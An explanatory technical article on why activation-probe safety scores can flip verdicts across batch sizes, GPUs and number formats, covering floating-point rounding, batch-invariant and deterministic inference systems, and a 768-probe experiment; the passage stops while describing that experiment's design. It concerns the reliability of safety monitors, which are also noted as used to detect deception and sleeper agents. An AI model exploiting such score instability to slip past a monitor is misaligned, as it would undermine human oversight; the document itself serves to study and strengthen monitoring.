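# Reproducibility of activation-probe safety scores across hardware and software

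## What a probe score is and why two computers can disagree on it

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal numbers of a language model and returns a score for some property of the text, such as whether a request has a harmful purpose. Whoever runs the probe compares the score with a threshold to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block the request or alert a human reviewer. Probes need very little compute, and in the last few years they have moved from research on how models work to screening live traffic.

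The same text, sent through the same model and probe, does not always get the same score. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after nearly every step, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. That order can change with the type of chip, the software version, or the number of other requests the chip is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the verdict when a score is close to the threshold. An auditor who recomputes an old verdict on another machine may then get the opposite answer, even though nobody made a mistake or tampered with anything.

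### From text to verdict

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's list, drawing on the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called an *activation*, and it can be written as a vector x with n entries. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and an n of 4,096.

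The designer of a probe chooses the layer and token position it reads. A *prompt position* is a token of the input, very often the last one, where the model has processed the whole request but not yet written anything. A *generated position* is a token the model has written. Two runs of the same request always share the prompt, but a rounding difference can be enough to make the model choose a different token in the second run. From then on, the probe is scoring a different text.

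The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each entry of the activation, plus one extra number, the bias:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets w and b so that s comes out high on examples with the property and low on the rest. The units of s are logits (log-odds), and the sigmoid function converts them into a probability:

p = sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The verdict is "yes" if s exceeds a threshold t. Some people report s as the score and others report p. Both give the same verdict if the threshold is converted to match, because the sigmoid is an increasing function. For example, p above 0.5 is equivalent to s above 0, and p above 0.99 to s above about 4.6. The distance between s and t is the *margin*.

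In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes of this kind at Anthropic to catch prompts that seek instructions for biological weapons. Other probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, using the 4,096 numbers from Llama-3.1-8B's last prompt token as input. The linear case is enough to show how rounding can affect a probe's verdict.

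Probes are appealing because they require little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds only 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, compared with roughly 8 billion of each for the model to process a single token. Cunningham and colleagues report that a separate safety classifier adds about 25% to inference cost when Claude 3.5 Haiku screens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a linear probe, they use a figure of 0.1% of the model's compute, which they mark as illustrative because the true figure depends on confidential details of the architecture. Even the much larger probe that Khatri and colleagues built ran in under a millisecond, while the model took 50 to 500 milliseconds to generate its answer.

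People use probes for a growing number of tasks. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) lists detecting deception, high-stakes conversations and "sleeper agents" (models with hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off), and cites work at Google and Anthropic on probes that now monitor production traffic for misuse.

### Why the order of an addition matters

Computers store fractions and very large numbers in *floating point*, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. Most numbers don't fit this format exactly, so the hardware has to round them. NVIDIA, which makes many of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models, gives the example of 2/3, whose binary digits never end, in its white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs*. The usual rule is to round to the nearest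 number the format can hold. If two are equally near, the hardware picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

Work on language models mostly uses three formats:

| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Largest value | Largest relative rounding error | Every whole number is exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 24 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% | 16,777,216 |
| fp16 | 16 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.05% | 2,048 |
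| bf16 | 16 | 8 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% | 256 |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between precision and range. fp16 has three more significant bits than bf16, while bf16 has the same wide range as fp32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that both formats round 1.00012 to 1.0, while fp32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004.

A single rounding does no harm to reproducibility, since every machine that follows the standard rounds the same way. The trouble starts with sums. In bf16 every whole number up to 256 has an exact form, but between 256 and 512 only the even ones do. Add 1 to 256, and the true answer, 257, lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The tie goes to 256. Add another 1 and the same thing happens again. Add the two 1s to each other first, however, and they make a 2, which is large enough to count:

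(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Suppose three of a probe's products wᵢxᵢ are 256, 1 and 1, and the rest are zero. The bias is −257, kept in fp32, and the score threshold is 0. Summing in the first order gives a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27, while summing in the second gives +1 and 0.73, so the verdict flips even though the activation and weights are the same.

Ordinary addition is *associative*, meaning that grouping doesn't change the result, but floating-point addition isn't associative in any format. In fp32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice changes nothing, while adding 2 gives 16,777,218. Small numbers can cause the same problem. Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders and get fp32 results that differ in the last two bits. Their other example, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0, gives the same result both ways in fp32, but in bf16 the sum is about 1.008 if the two small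 numbers are added first and exactly 1 if they aren't. Cancellation can make the discrepancy larger. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) uses 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1, whose sum is 1 if the two large numbers cancel before the 1 is added and 0 if they cancel afterward.

None of this is a hardware fault. NVIDIA gives the example of a dot product of two four-entry vectors, the same operation as w·x. A plain loop adds the four products one after another, while a parallel method adds them in two pairs and then adds the two subtotals. Both methods follow the standard at every step, and each gives identical results on any compliant machine, but their results may differ from each other. The standard fixes the result of a single addition and leaves the arrangement of a long sum to the programmer. A GPU gets its speed by dividing a sum among thousands of arithmetic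 units, so many arrangements are possible. The *kernel* (the program that carries out one operation on the GPU) determines which one is used. This arrangement is usually called the *reduction order*.

The 256 example exaggerates, though. Real kernels seldom keep a running total in bf16. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a note in the documentation of the most common software framework for such models, multiplications of 16-bit matrices typically accumulate their sums in fp32. There, 256 + 1 + 1 is 258 in either order and the flip disappears. (Not quite always: some GPUs cut a few intermediate totals down to 16 bits for speed, and for bf16 PyTorch permits this by default.)

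Accumulating in fp32 removes the problem for some sums. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that a sum is exact in every possible order if, when all its terms are written as whole multiples of one common power of two, the absolute values of those multiples add up to less than 2²⁴. Every partial sum then fits within the 24 significant bits of fp32 and needs no rounding, except at the extremes of the exponent range. The condition held for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication outputs in the paper's training runs, which used a 4-bit format with very short products. A product of two bf16 numbers can need 16 significant bits, and a sum of 4,096 such products can need 28, even when all have the same scale. Ordinary 16-bit inference therefore has no such guarantee, and the last few bits of the fp32 total depend on the order of addition.

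The kernel then typically rounds that total back to bf16 before the next operation. This rounding removes most of the small differences but enlarges a few. Suppose two orders give 257 and 257.00003, which are neighbours in fp32. Because 257 is exactly halfway between the bf16 values 256 and 258, the tie rule rounds it down to 256, while 257.00003 rounds up to 258. The difference has grown from one fp32 step to one bf16 step, which is 65,536 times as wide. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* notes more generally that some fp32 differences disappear on conversion to a lower precision, while others survive and can disturb the model's next computations.

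A model repeats this sum-and-round step for thousands of entries in each layer, and each layer works on the slightly altered output of the one before. By the time a probe reads the activation, it has changed by about as much as the format's precision would suggest. When Khatri changed only the batch size (how many requests the GPU processes together) in bf16, the typical activation at the last prompt token moved by 1.3% of its length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% in Qwen3-8B and 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. In fp16, activations moved about one eighth as much in the two models that could run in it, as expected from the format's three extra bits of precision.

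### How far the noise moves a score

Most of a 1% change in the activation has no effect on the probe's score.

Call the activation in the second run x + d, where d is the noise. The new score is

s′ = w·(x + d) + b = s + w·d

so the shift is w·d exactly. The probe computes a sum of its own as well, but if it does so in fp32 its rounding is far finer than the bf16 rounding already inside x. The dot product w·d equals |w||d|cos θ, where the bars mean length and θ is the angle between the noise and the weights. In the worst case the noise points straight along w, and the shift is |w||d|.

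With thousands of dimensions a randomly chosen direction hardly ever comes near that worst case. Turn the coordinate axes so that w lies along the first of them. The squared entries of d add up to |d|², and if the noise has no preferred direction, each of the n entries contributes |d|²/n on average. The part of d that lies along w is then about |d|/√n, which gives

typical shift ≈ |w||d| / √n

With n = 4,096, an activation of length 100, noise of 1% (so |d| = 1) and weights of length 2, the typical shift is 2 × 1 / √4,096 = 2/64, or about 0.03 logits. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4, so this shift changes the probability by at most 0.008. Around p = 0.99 the slope is about 0.01, and the same shift changes the probability by only 0.0003. A discrepancy between two runs can therefore look negligible in p but ordinary in s. If the noise pointed straight along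 w, the shift would be 2 logits, 64 times as much.

The weak point of the estimate is its assumption of a random direction. Khatri found that the noise is largest in the directions in which the activations vary most, with a median rank correlation of 0.88, and a probe may well rely on those directions. If the noise and the weights both lay within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, and were random within those, then √100 would replace √4,096 and the typical shift would be 0.2 logits. The general formula for the typical shift is √(wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. It reduces to the simple version when the noise is spread evenly. Anyone who can run the same few hundred prompts in two configurations can measure the shifts directly instead of using the formula.

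Many probes first standardise the activation by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For those probes, the w in the formula is the trained weight divided by that standard deviation.

### How often a shift changes the verdict

A shift of 0.03 logits does nothing to a score of 3. It changes the verdict only if the threshold happens to lie between the old score and the new one. Suppose the noise raises a score by δ. The verdict flips from "no" to "yes" only if the old score was less than δ below the threshold. The share of examples in that strip is its width, δ, times the density of scores there, meaning the fraction of examples per logit. A downward shift works the same way from the other side. Averaged over all shifts,

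flip rate ≈ (density of scores at the threshold) × (mean absolute shift)

The formula assumes that the density barely changes across such a narrow strip and that the noise near the threshold doesn't depend on which side an example is on.

For bell-shaped noise, the mean absolute shift is about 0.8 times the typical shift computed above, or 0.025 logits. If 2% of all examples score within half a logit of the threshold on either side, the density is 0.02 per logit. The flip rate is then 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005, or one example in 2,000, which means 500 different verdicts on a million screened prompts. Khatri measured 0.14% for probes that read the prompt when the batch size changed in bf16. That is the same order of magnitude, but the 2% here is an invented figure, so the closeness shouldn't count as confirmation.

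Practically all 500 flips come from the 0.4% of the million examples with margins below 0.1 logits. An example exactly on the threshold flips about half the time, while one with a margin of 0.1, a little over three times the typical shift, flips less than once in a thousand. Anyone with a record of the scores could have predicted that the two runs would agree on the other 99.6%.

The same arithmetic explains why higher precision helps so much. Using fp16 cuts both the noise and the flip rate by a factor of eight, bringing the flip rate to one in 16,000. In fp32, Khatri found that changing the batch size moved Gemma-3-4B's prompt activations by about 0.00005% of their length. With the same weights and density, the two formulas then give one flip in 40 million, so a test on a few hundred thousand examples would probably find none.

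The estimate is not valid at generated positions once the two runs have produced different tokens. The shift is then the difference between the scores of two texts, which can be several logits, and the density at the threshold no longer describes the examples at risk of crossing it.

### What "the same result" can mean

Claims that a score is reproducible are hard to compare, because people hold the results to different standards. Four are in use:

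- bitwise identical scores: the two runs agree in every stored bit of every score;
- scores within a tolerance: no score differs by more than a limit that the checker has set, for example 0.01 in probability;
- identical verdicts: every example falls on the same side of the threshold in both runs;
- equal aggregate accuracy: both runs get the same share of examples right, though perhaps not the same examples.

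Bitwise identity implies all the others, but it is also the easiest to lose. In Khatri's experiment with Gemma-3-4B in fp32, no prompt activation was bitwise identical across batch sizes, but the verdicts all stayed the same.

Two scores can agree within a tolerance and still give different verdicts, or differ by more than the tolerance and give the same verdict. With a threshold of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, scores of 0.498 and 0.502 pass the tolerance check but give opposite verdicts, while scores of 0.90 and 0.97 fail the check but give the same verdict. A checker who cares about the decision therefore has to look at how far the scores are from the threshold as well as how far apart they are. A tolerance check also misses any error small enough to fall within the tolerance. Rhyner and colleagues mention this problem in kernel testing, where tolerances can let many incorrect programs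 through.

Equal accuracy is the weakest of the four. Two harmful prompts might score 0.498 and 0.503 in the first run, and 0.502 and 0.497 in the second. Each run catches one of the two, so accuracy is 50% both times, and neither score moves by more than 0.01, yet both verdicts change. The flip-rate formula shows that such cancellation is to be expected. The flip rate depends on the mean *absolute* shift, while the change in the number of flagged examples depends on the plain mean shift, in which upward and downward movements cancel. Rounding noise should be about as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Of 500 flips in a million, about 250 would go each way, and the number of flagged prompts would typically change by only about 20. In Khatri's data, 2.76% of verdicts changed for probes that read the twentieth generated token, while accuracy on the same examples moved by 0.31 percentage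 points. Such changes matter little to someone checking whether a filter works as well on a new server, but a person whose message was blocked will want to know about the individual verdict.

The other half of any such claim is what changed between the two runs.

Often the operator has only run the same request again, on the same machine and in the same batch. Such a *repeated run* is usually expected to give bitwise identical results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the software and the shape of the input fully determine the reduction order, so chance timing inside the GPU doesn't affect it. The exception is a kernel that uses *atomic additions*, in which parts of the GPU add their partial sums to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Such a kernel can return different bits on two runs even when nothing has changed. For its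 matrix library, cuBLAS, NVIDIA guarantees that the same version gives the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of multiprocessors, according to documentation quoted by a user in *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a thread on the company's developer forum. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee this across versions.

In a *changed batch*, the same request runs on the same machine but alongside different requests. A kernel may split its sums differently for 16 requests than for 4. Common kernels lack *batch invariance*, which means that the result for one request doesn't depend on the others in the batch. PyTorch warns that the first element of a batched matrix product may not equal, bit for bit, the product of the first elements alone. Settings that make repeated runs identical don't prevent this. Khatri ran every experiment in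 PyTorch's deterministic mode, and the bf16 activations still changed with the batch size.

The most can differ when the *device or software version changes*. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two generations of GPU may select different kernels for the same multiplication, and that their matrix units also differ in undocumented details of internal rounding. PyTorch doesn't guarantee bitwise-identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms. NVIDIA warns that one of its own libraries may give different bits for identical inputs if the architecture or number of threads changes. Repeatable results on one machine are therefore poor evidence that another machine will match. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that a training run can repeat perfectly on its own GPU and still differ from an identical run on another model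 of GPU. According to Rhyner and colleagues, even fixing the reduction order everywhere wouldn't be enough, because vendors round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently.

Some software now lets the programmer choose how reproducible its results should be. In March 2026 NVIDIA described three settings for the summation routine in CUB, one of its basic GPU libraries. The loosest allows atomic additions and does not guarantee identical results between runs. The default guarantees bit-identical results on every run on the same GPU with the same launch settings. The strictest guarantees them across different GPUs but takes 20% to 30% longer on large sums. These settings apply only to that routine, and a language model's forward pass consists mostly of other operations.

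A reproducibility claim for a probe therefore needs to state both a standard and a condition. An operator who sends the same prompt through one idle server twice and gets bit-identical scores has met the strictest standard under the mildest condition. That test doesn't show what score the prompt would have received at a busy hour, in a batch with fifteen other prompts.

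## The same request processed in different batches

A GPU can apply a model's weights to many requests in little more time than it needs for one, so servers process requests in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these batches change. During *prefill* the model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. During *decode* it writes one token per request at each step. Serving engines (the programs that run a model for many users, such as the open-source vLLM and SGLang) admit new requests and remove finished ones between steps. A request with a 500-token answer may pass through hundreds of different batches, and the user does not see or control them.

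Much of the later work on this problem builds on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote in September 2025. It starts by observing that commercial services and people's own servers both return different answers to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding should prevent this, because the model always takes the most probable token.

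### Random timing is the wrong explanation

In kernels that use atomic additions, thousands of GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. This is the usual explanation for why results differ between runs. Thinking Machines Lab tested it on matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates a language model's computation. The lab multiplied the same two 2,048 × 2,048 bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

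The forward pass of a language model (one trip through all the layers) typically contains no atomic additions, because kernels seldom need them. A batch usually has enough rows for each GPU core to compute a whole sum by itself. When it doesn't, the kernel can split each sum into parts, for example 100 numbers into five groups of 20, and add the subtotals in a fixed order regardless of which core finishes first.

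A server that receives the same requests in the same batches will therefore return exactly the same bits. But each user sends only one of those requests. The server's load sets the batch size, which affects the reduction order, and the load looks random to any one user. In Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration, multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix gave results that differed by up to 1,669 depending on whether the row was processed alone or as the first of 2,048 rows. The difference is unusually large because the sums have running totals of around a billion that nearly cancel, which magnifies the rounding error. Both results repeat exactly when the script runs again. Batch size also affects results on CPUs and Google's TPUs.

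This is also why PyTorch's deterministic mode doesn't help. According to the documentation for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, an operation in this mode always produces the same output from the same input on the same software and hardware. PyTorch replaces nondeterministic algorithms with repeatable ones and stops with an error where it has none, as with running sums of floating-point numbers on a GPU. It also prevents its compiler from timing several versions of a kernel and keeping the fastest, since the fastest version could differ between runs.

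For a matrix multiplication, though, "the same input" means the whole batch. A batch of four requests and a batch of sixteen are different inputs, and the guarantee covers each separately. It doesn't ensure that a row included in both batches will produce the same result. In *Varying batch size for pre-trained model changes inference result*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user with the mode switched on compared an image-recognition network's output for a single picture with its output for the same picture in a batch of 32. The reply was that small numerical errors are expected. The same limit explains why the mode didn't keep Khatri's activations from changing.

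### Where each operation loses batch invariance

Zhao and colleagues give batch invariance a formal definition. Write F_n(X)_i for the output that a kernel gives for row i of a batch X with n rows. The kernel is batch-invariant if

F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j whenever row i of X equals row j of X′,

for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j. Operations that treat each number separately, such as multiplying every entry by 2, can be assumed to meet this condition. Thinking Machines Lab therefore looks only at the three operations that add numbers up: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

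**RMSNorm** brings a token's activation to a standard scale by dividing every entry by the square root of the mean of the squared entries, then multiplying by a learned weight. Computing the mean requires a sum over the token's whole row. When there are at least as many rows as cores, each core takes whole rows and sums each one in the same way, whether the batch has 200 rows or 2,000. With only four rows, most of the cores would have nothing to do, so a fast kernel splits each row across several. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, two cores add the row in pairs in a batch of one, while a single core adds it number by number in a larger batch. These are the two orders in NVIDIA's four-number example.

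The simplest fix is never to split a row. This leaves some cores idle when batches are small, but small batches finish quickly anyway. The alternative is to split every row the same way at every batch size, which creates unnecessary work in large batches.

**Matrix multiplication** produces a table of dot products. The kernel cuts the table into rectangular tiles and gives each core a tile, so each dot product is normally computed within one core. A 1,024 × 1,024 table cut into 128 × 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The kernel may then use *split-K*, where K is the length of the dot products: two cores each compute half of every dot product in a tile, and the halves are added at the end. Split-K is faster only below some batch size, so the reduction order changes with the load.

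Tile size causes a second problem. A GPU's matrix units process numbers in blocks, or tiles, and the instructions for different tile sizes may add in different orders internally. An instruction for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so the software switches to a smaller one. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use the matrix units at all.

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to compile one configuration, without split-K, and use it for every shape. The lab reports a performance loss of about 20% compared with NVIDIA's cuBLAS. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss for the same kernels. On one of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices, they peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63% below cuBLAS's 527 trillion. The slowdown depends heavily on the shape. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of batch-invariant multiplication, it reached a factor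 of 36 for long dot products and shrank as the output became wider, which gave the cores more independent work.

**Attention** is the step in which a token uses information from earlier tokens. The model stores two vectors for each earlier token, a *key* and a *value*, in a *KV cache*, and attention sums over all of them. During decode, each request adds only one new token, which leaves little work to run in parallel, but the list of earlier tokens may be thousands long. Kernels therefore divide the list among GPU cores (*split-KV*). Unlike split-K, split-KV is hard to give up, because without it a single request with a long history can take a very long time.

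Ordinary kernels calculate how many pieces would fill the GPU and divide the earlier tokens evenly among them. With 1,000 earlier tokens and room for four pieces, each core gets 250. On a busier GPU, two pieces of 500 may be enough, which changes the subtotals. Always using four pieces wouldn't fully solve this, because token 900 might be processed on its own, with four pieces of 225, or together with the hundred tokens after it, with four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of the pieces. At 256 tokens each, 1,000 tokens make three full pieces and one of 232, and the boundaries always fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768.

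### Cached and chunked prompts

The last example did not depend on other users' requests in the batch. The reduction order can also change because the server splits a single request differently, as two common optimisations do.

*Prefix caching* saves the keys and values of text that many prompts begin with, such as a long system prompt, so that the server doesn't have to process it again. Whether a request benefits depends on what other people have sent recently. Suppose the attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 of a prompt's 128 tokens are already in the cache. A kernel that handles cached and new tokens separately needs five blocks, three for the 80 cached tokens and two for the 48 new ones, with a partly filled block in the middle. Without the cache, it needs four full blocks. Thinking Machines Lab proposes writing the new keys and values into the cache before the kernel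 starts, so that the kernel processes one list of 128 in both cases.

*Chunked prefill* divides long prompts into chunks so that other users don't have to wait while the server processes a whole document. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, describes two prompts of 6,000 tokens each, with chunks of up to 8,192 tokens and attention pieces of 2,048. The default scheduler fills the first chunk with all of prompt A and 2,192 tokens of prompt B. This cuts B's second piece after 144 tokens, and the position of the cut depends on the length of A. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so the chunk ends after B's first piece, and B's second piece is later processed whole.

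The boundary between prefill and decode has the same effect. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that a request with 100 prompt tokens and 50 generated ones groups its keys differently from a request that prefills all 150. This complicates checking an old conversation, because it takes less compute to run the finished text through the model in a single pass, but the original server generated the replies token by token.

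### One prompt, 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The lab got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. When it repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

All the original answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The activations had probably differed from the start, even while the tokens were identical.

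This was one prompt on one model, but later tests on other models gave similar results. LMSYS sampled Qwen3-8B 50 times in each of several tests. In one, it randomly batched prompts of different lengths taken from the same long text. One prompt got 18 different outputs in normal mode, but in deterministic mode each prompt got the same output every time. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 school-maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark through SGLang at three levels of load. In default mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text varied on 790 problems, but its final answer varied on only 33.

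Xin and colleagues also used a stricter test, which compares the stored bits of the log-probabilities of the first 16 output tokens. It can detect a numerical change even if every token stays the same, so it is more informative about probes than a comparison of texts. On Llama-3.1-70B, default SGLang failed 9 of 26 comparisons. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM passed every comparison that applied to them.

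### What deterministic modes cost and support

Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with outputs of 90 to 110 tokens. Default vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default.

SGLang adopted the kernels within weeks. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34.35% across six measurements, which covered two attention kernels at three text lengths and ranged from 24% to 46%. LMSYS and Thinking Machines Lab timed different workloads, so this figure is not directly comparable with the lab's 61.5%, although LMSYS presents it as an improvement. LMSYS recommended the slower mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

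Measurements on larger models and under heavier load show greater slowdowns. Xin and colleagues served two models on four GPUs each and found that, depending on the load, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as the default, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from runs in which the deterministic mode couldn't keep up and requests queued up. A single deterministic request can also slow the rest of its batch. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests in SGLang and only one needed a deterministic answer, total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

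Both projects have since expanded their support. The table shows the support described in SGLang's documentation and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* as of November 2026. The hardware listed for SGLang comes from the LMSYS post.

| | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Status | optional mode | optional mode, in beta |
| Hardware | NVIDIA; AMD with the Triton attention kernel | NVIDIA from the A100 generation on, AMD Instinct, Intel GPUs with Triton |
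| Models | examples for Qwen3-8B, Llama and Qwen3-30B-A3B | a tested list that includes Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, gpt-oss and Gemma 2 |
| Random sampling | yes, with a fixed seed | yes, with a fixed seed |
| Chunked prefill | yes | not stated |
| Prefix caching | yes with FlashAttention-3 and Triton, no with FlashInfer | not stated |
| One model on several GPUs | not stated | yes, if the data the GPUs exchange comes in multiples of 16 bytes |

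At launch, SGLang's mode didn't support *mixture-of-experts* models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which send each token through only some of their weights. It was also limited to one or two GPUs per model, but Xin and colleagues later found that the mode was batch-invariant on four. vLLM's list of tested models includes two of the three in Khatri's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Gemma-3-4B isn't on the list, but vLLM's developers say that unlisted models may also work.

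It is less clear whether vLLM's batch-invariant mode works with prefix caching. In August 2026, *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, the project's task list, still listed prefix caching under "nice to have", but Xin and colleagues ran the mode with prefix caching on and found no differences.

Results from their own system, Detent, suggest that most of the slowdown is avoidable. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant once they start, but the engine chooses which kernel to run, and with what settings, based on the batch. Detent identifies the few values in that choice that depend on the batch and fixes them in advance at whatever setting is fastest for the expected traffic. Its median time per output token was 8% to 11% above the default. The results are identical only while those values stay fixed, so retuning the server changes the exact numerical results. On GSM8K, answers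 served with the settings for light load could differ in wording from answers served with the settings for heavy load.

Fixing the reduction order isn't enough on servers that store activations in an 8-bit format and compute a single scale factor for the whole batch. A large activation in one user's request then changes how another user's activations are rounded. Xin and colleagues note that batch invariance in this format requires a separate scale for each token or a scale fixed in advance.

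### Rechecking the tokens

LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their output afterward. Gond and colleagues ran requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then in ordinary batches. The two outputs typically matched for the first few hundred tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch. If one token in several hundred is wrong, it makes sense to correct it before the model generates more text from it.

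The method relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. A kernel is *position-invariant* if a row keeps its output when it moves to another place in a batch of the same size. Most standard kernels meet this condition, because they pick one reduction order for each shape and apply it to every row. LLM-42 works as follows:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other requests, so the first output token is already reproducible.
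2. It then decodes a fixed number of tokens (32 or 64, for example) in ordinary batches, but doesn't release them yet.
3. It runs the model over those tokens again in one pass that always has the same shape, with dummy tokens as padding if the text ends early.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the next token from the checking pass, and throws the rest away.
5. It replaces the keys and values from the fast pass with those from the checking pass, and continues from there.

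The second pass adds little overhead because it processes all the tokens in parallel, like a prompt. Longer windows reduce the overhead further, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The server recomputed 6.8% of its tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together. It checks only requests that require deterministic output. In the test with eleven requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of the default mode. The prototype can't share cached prefixes between requests, and each check briefly pauses all other requests.

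This procedure guarantees the same text, but not the same activations for a probe that reads them while the text is being generated. The choice of a token depends only on which logit is highest. If the top token leads by 3 logits, the activation can shift by 1% in some direction without changing which token is chosen. The checking pass then approves the token, but the probe has already returned a score from the fast pass, whose activations may be different next time. Gond and colleagues point out that the KV cache can likewise be inconsistent even when every token has passed, which is why step 5 is included.

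The obvious solution is for the probe to read activations from the checking pass instead. That pass runs the same tokens through the whole model in a fixed reduction order, so the activations of the accepted tokens should also be reproducible. The score would arrive up to a window later, but still in time to block the text, because the server doesn't release tokens until they pass the check. This follows from the design, but the experiments in *LLM-42* cover tokens and speed, not activations. A probe that reads only the prompt doesn't need this, since step 1 already processes the prompt reproducibly.

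Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, makes the first pass reproducible. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every decode step with dummy tokens to a fixed size (256 rows in their tests). It also turns off split-KV during decode and fixes the order in which GPUs add their results together, because the standard versions of both operations aren't position-invariant. The proof is by induction. Two runs have the same state after the prompt. If they have the same state before a decode step, the fixed shape gives them the same logits and the same new keys and values, so they also have the same state afterward. On three large models, each of 32 prompts produced the same tokens and log-probabilities alone as in a batch of 32.

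CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. CoRun suits a nearly full server. It was slower than the batch-invariant kernels with a single active request and padding beyond 64 rows, because nearly all the computation was on dummy tokens. Its guarantee also requires the hardware, kernel versions, number format and number of GPUs to stay the same.

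## An experiment with 768 probes

Batching changes a model's activations slightly, which can be enough to flip a probe's verdict. In a September 2026 preprint, Khatri measured how often this happens, in what appears to be the only direct test of the question for activation probes. Khatri trained 768 probes, each under a single serving configuration, and checked whether they gave the same verdicts on the same texts under other configurations.

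Averaged over all the configurations, 0.076% of verdicts (about one in 1,300) changed when the probe read the prompt, compared with 2.76% when it read the twentieth generated token. In nearly all of the cases where a verdict changed at the twentieth token, the model had written different text in the two runs.

### The design

The experiment used three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes learned two simple tasks. One was to tell positive from negative film-review sentences, using the 10,662 in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. The other was to spot spam among 5,159 text messages. Khatri kept 1,066 sentences and 804 messages for testing, so every result about verdicts comes from the same 1,870 texts.

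Each model read a text, padded to 128 tokens, and continued it for 20 tokens with greedy decoding. Khatri left out chat formatting, so the models continued a film review or a text message rather than answering a user. The runs covered batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in fp32, bf16 and fp16. Khatri saved activations at four depths (after the third layer and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's layers) and four positions (the last prompt token and generated tokens 5, 10 and 20). The results exclude Gemma-3-4B's fp16 runs because its activations overflowed in that format.

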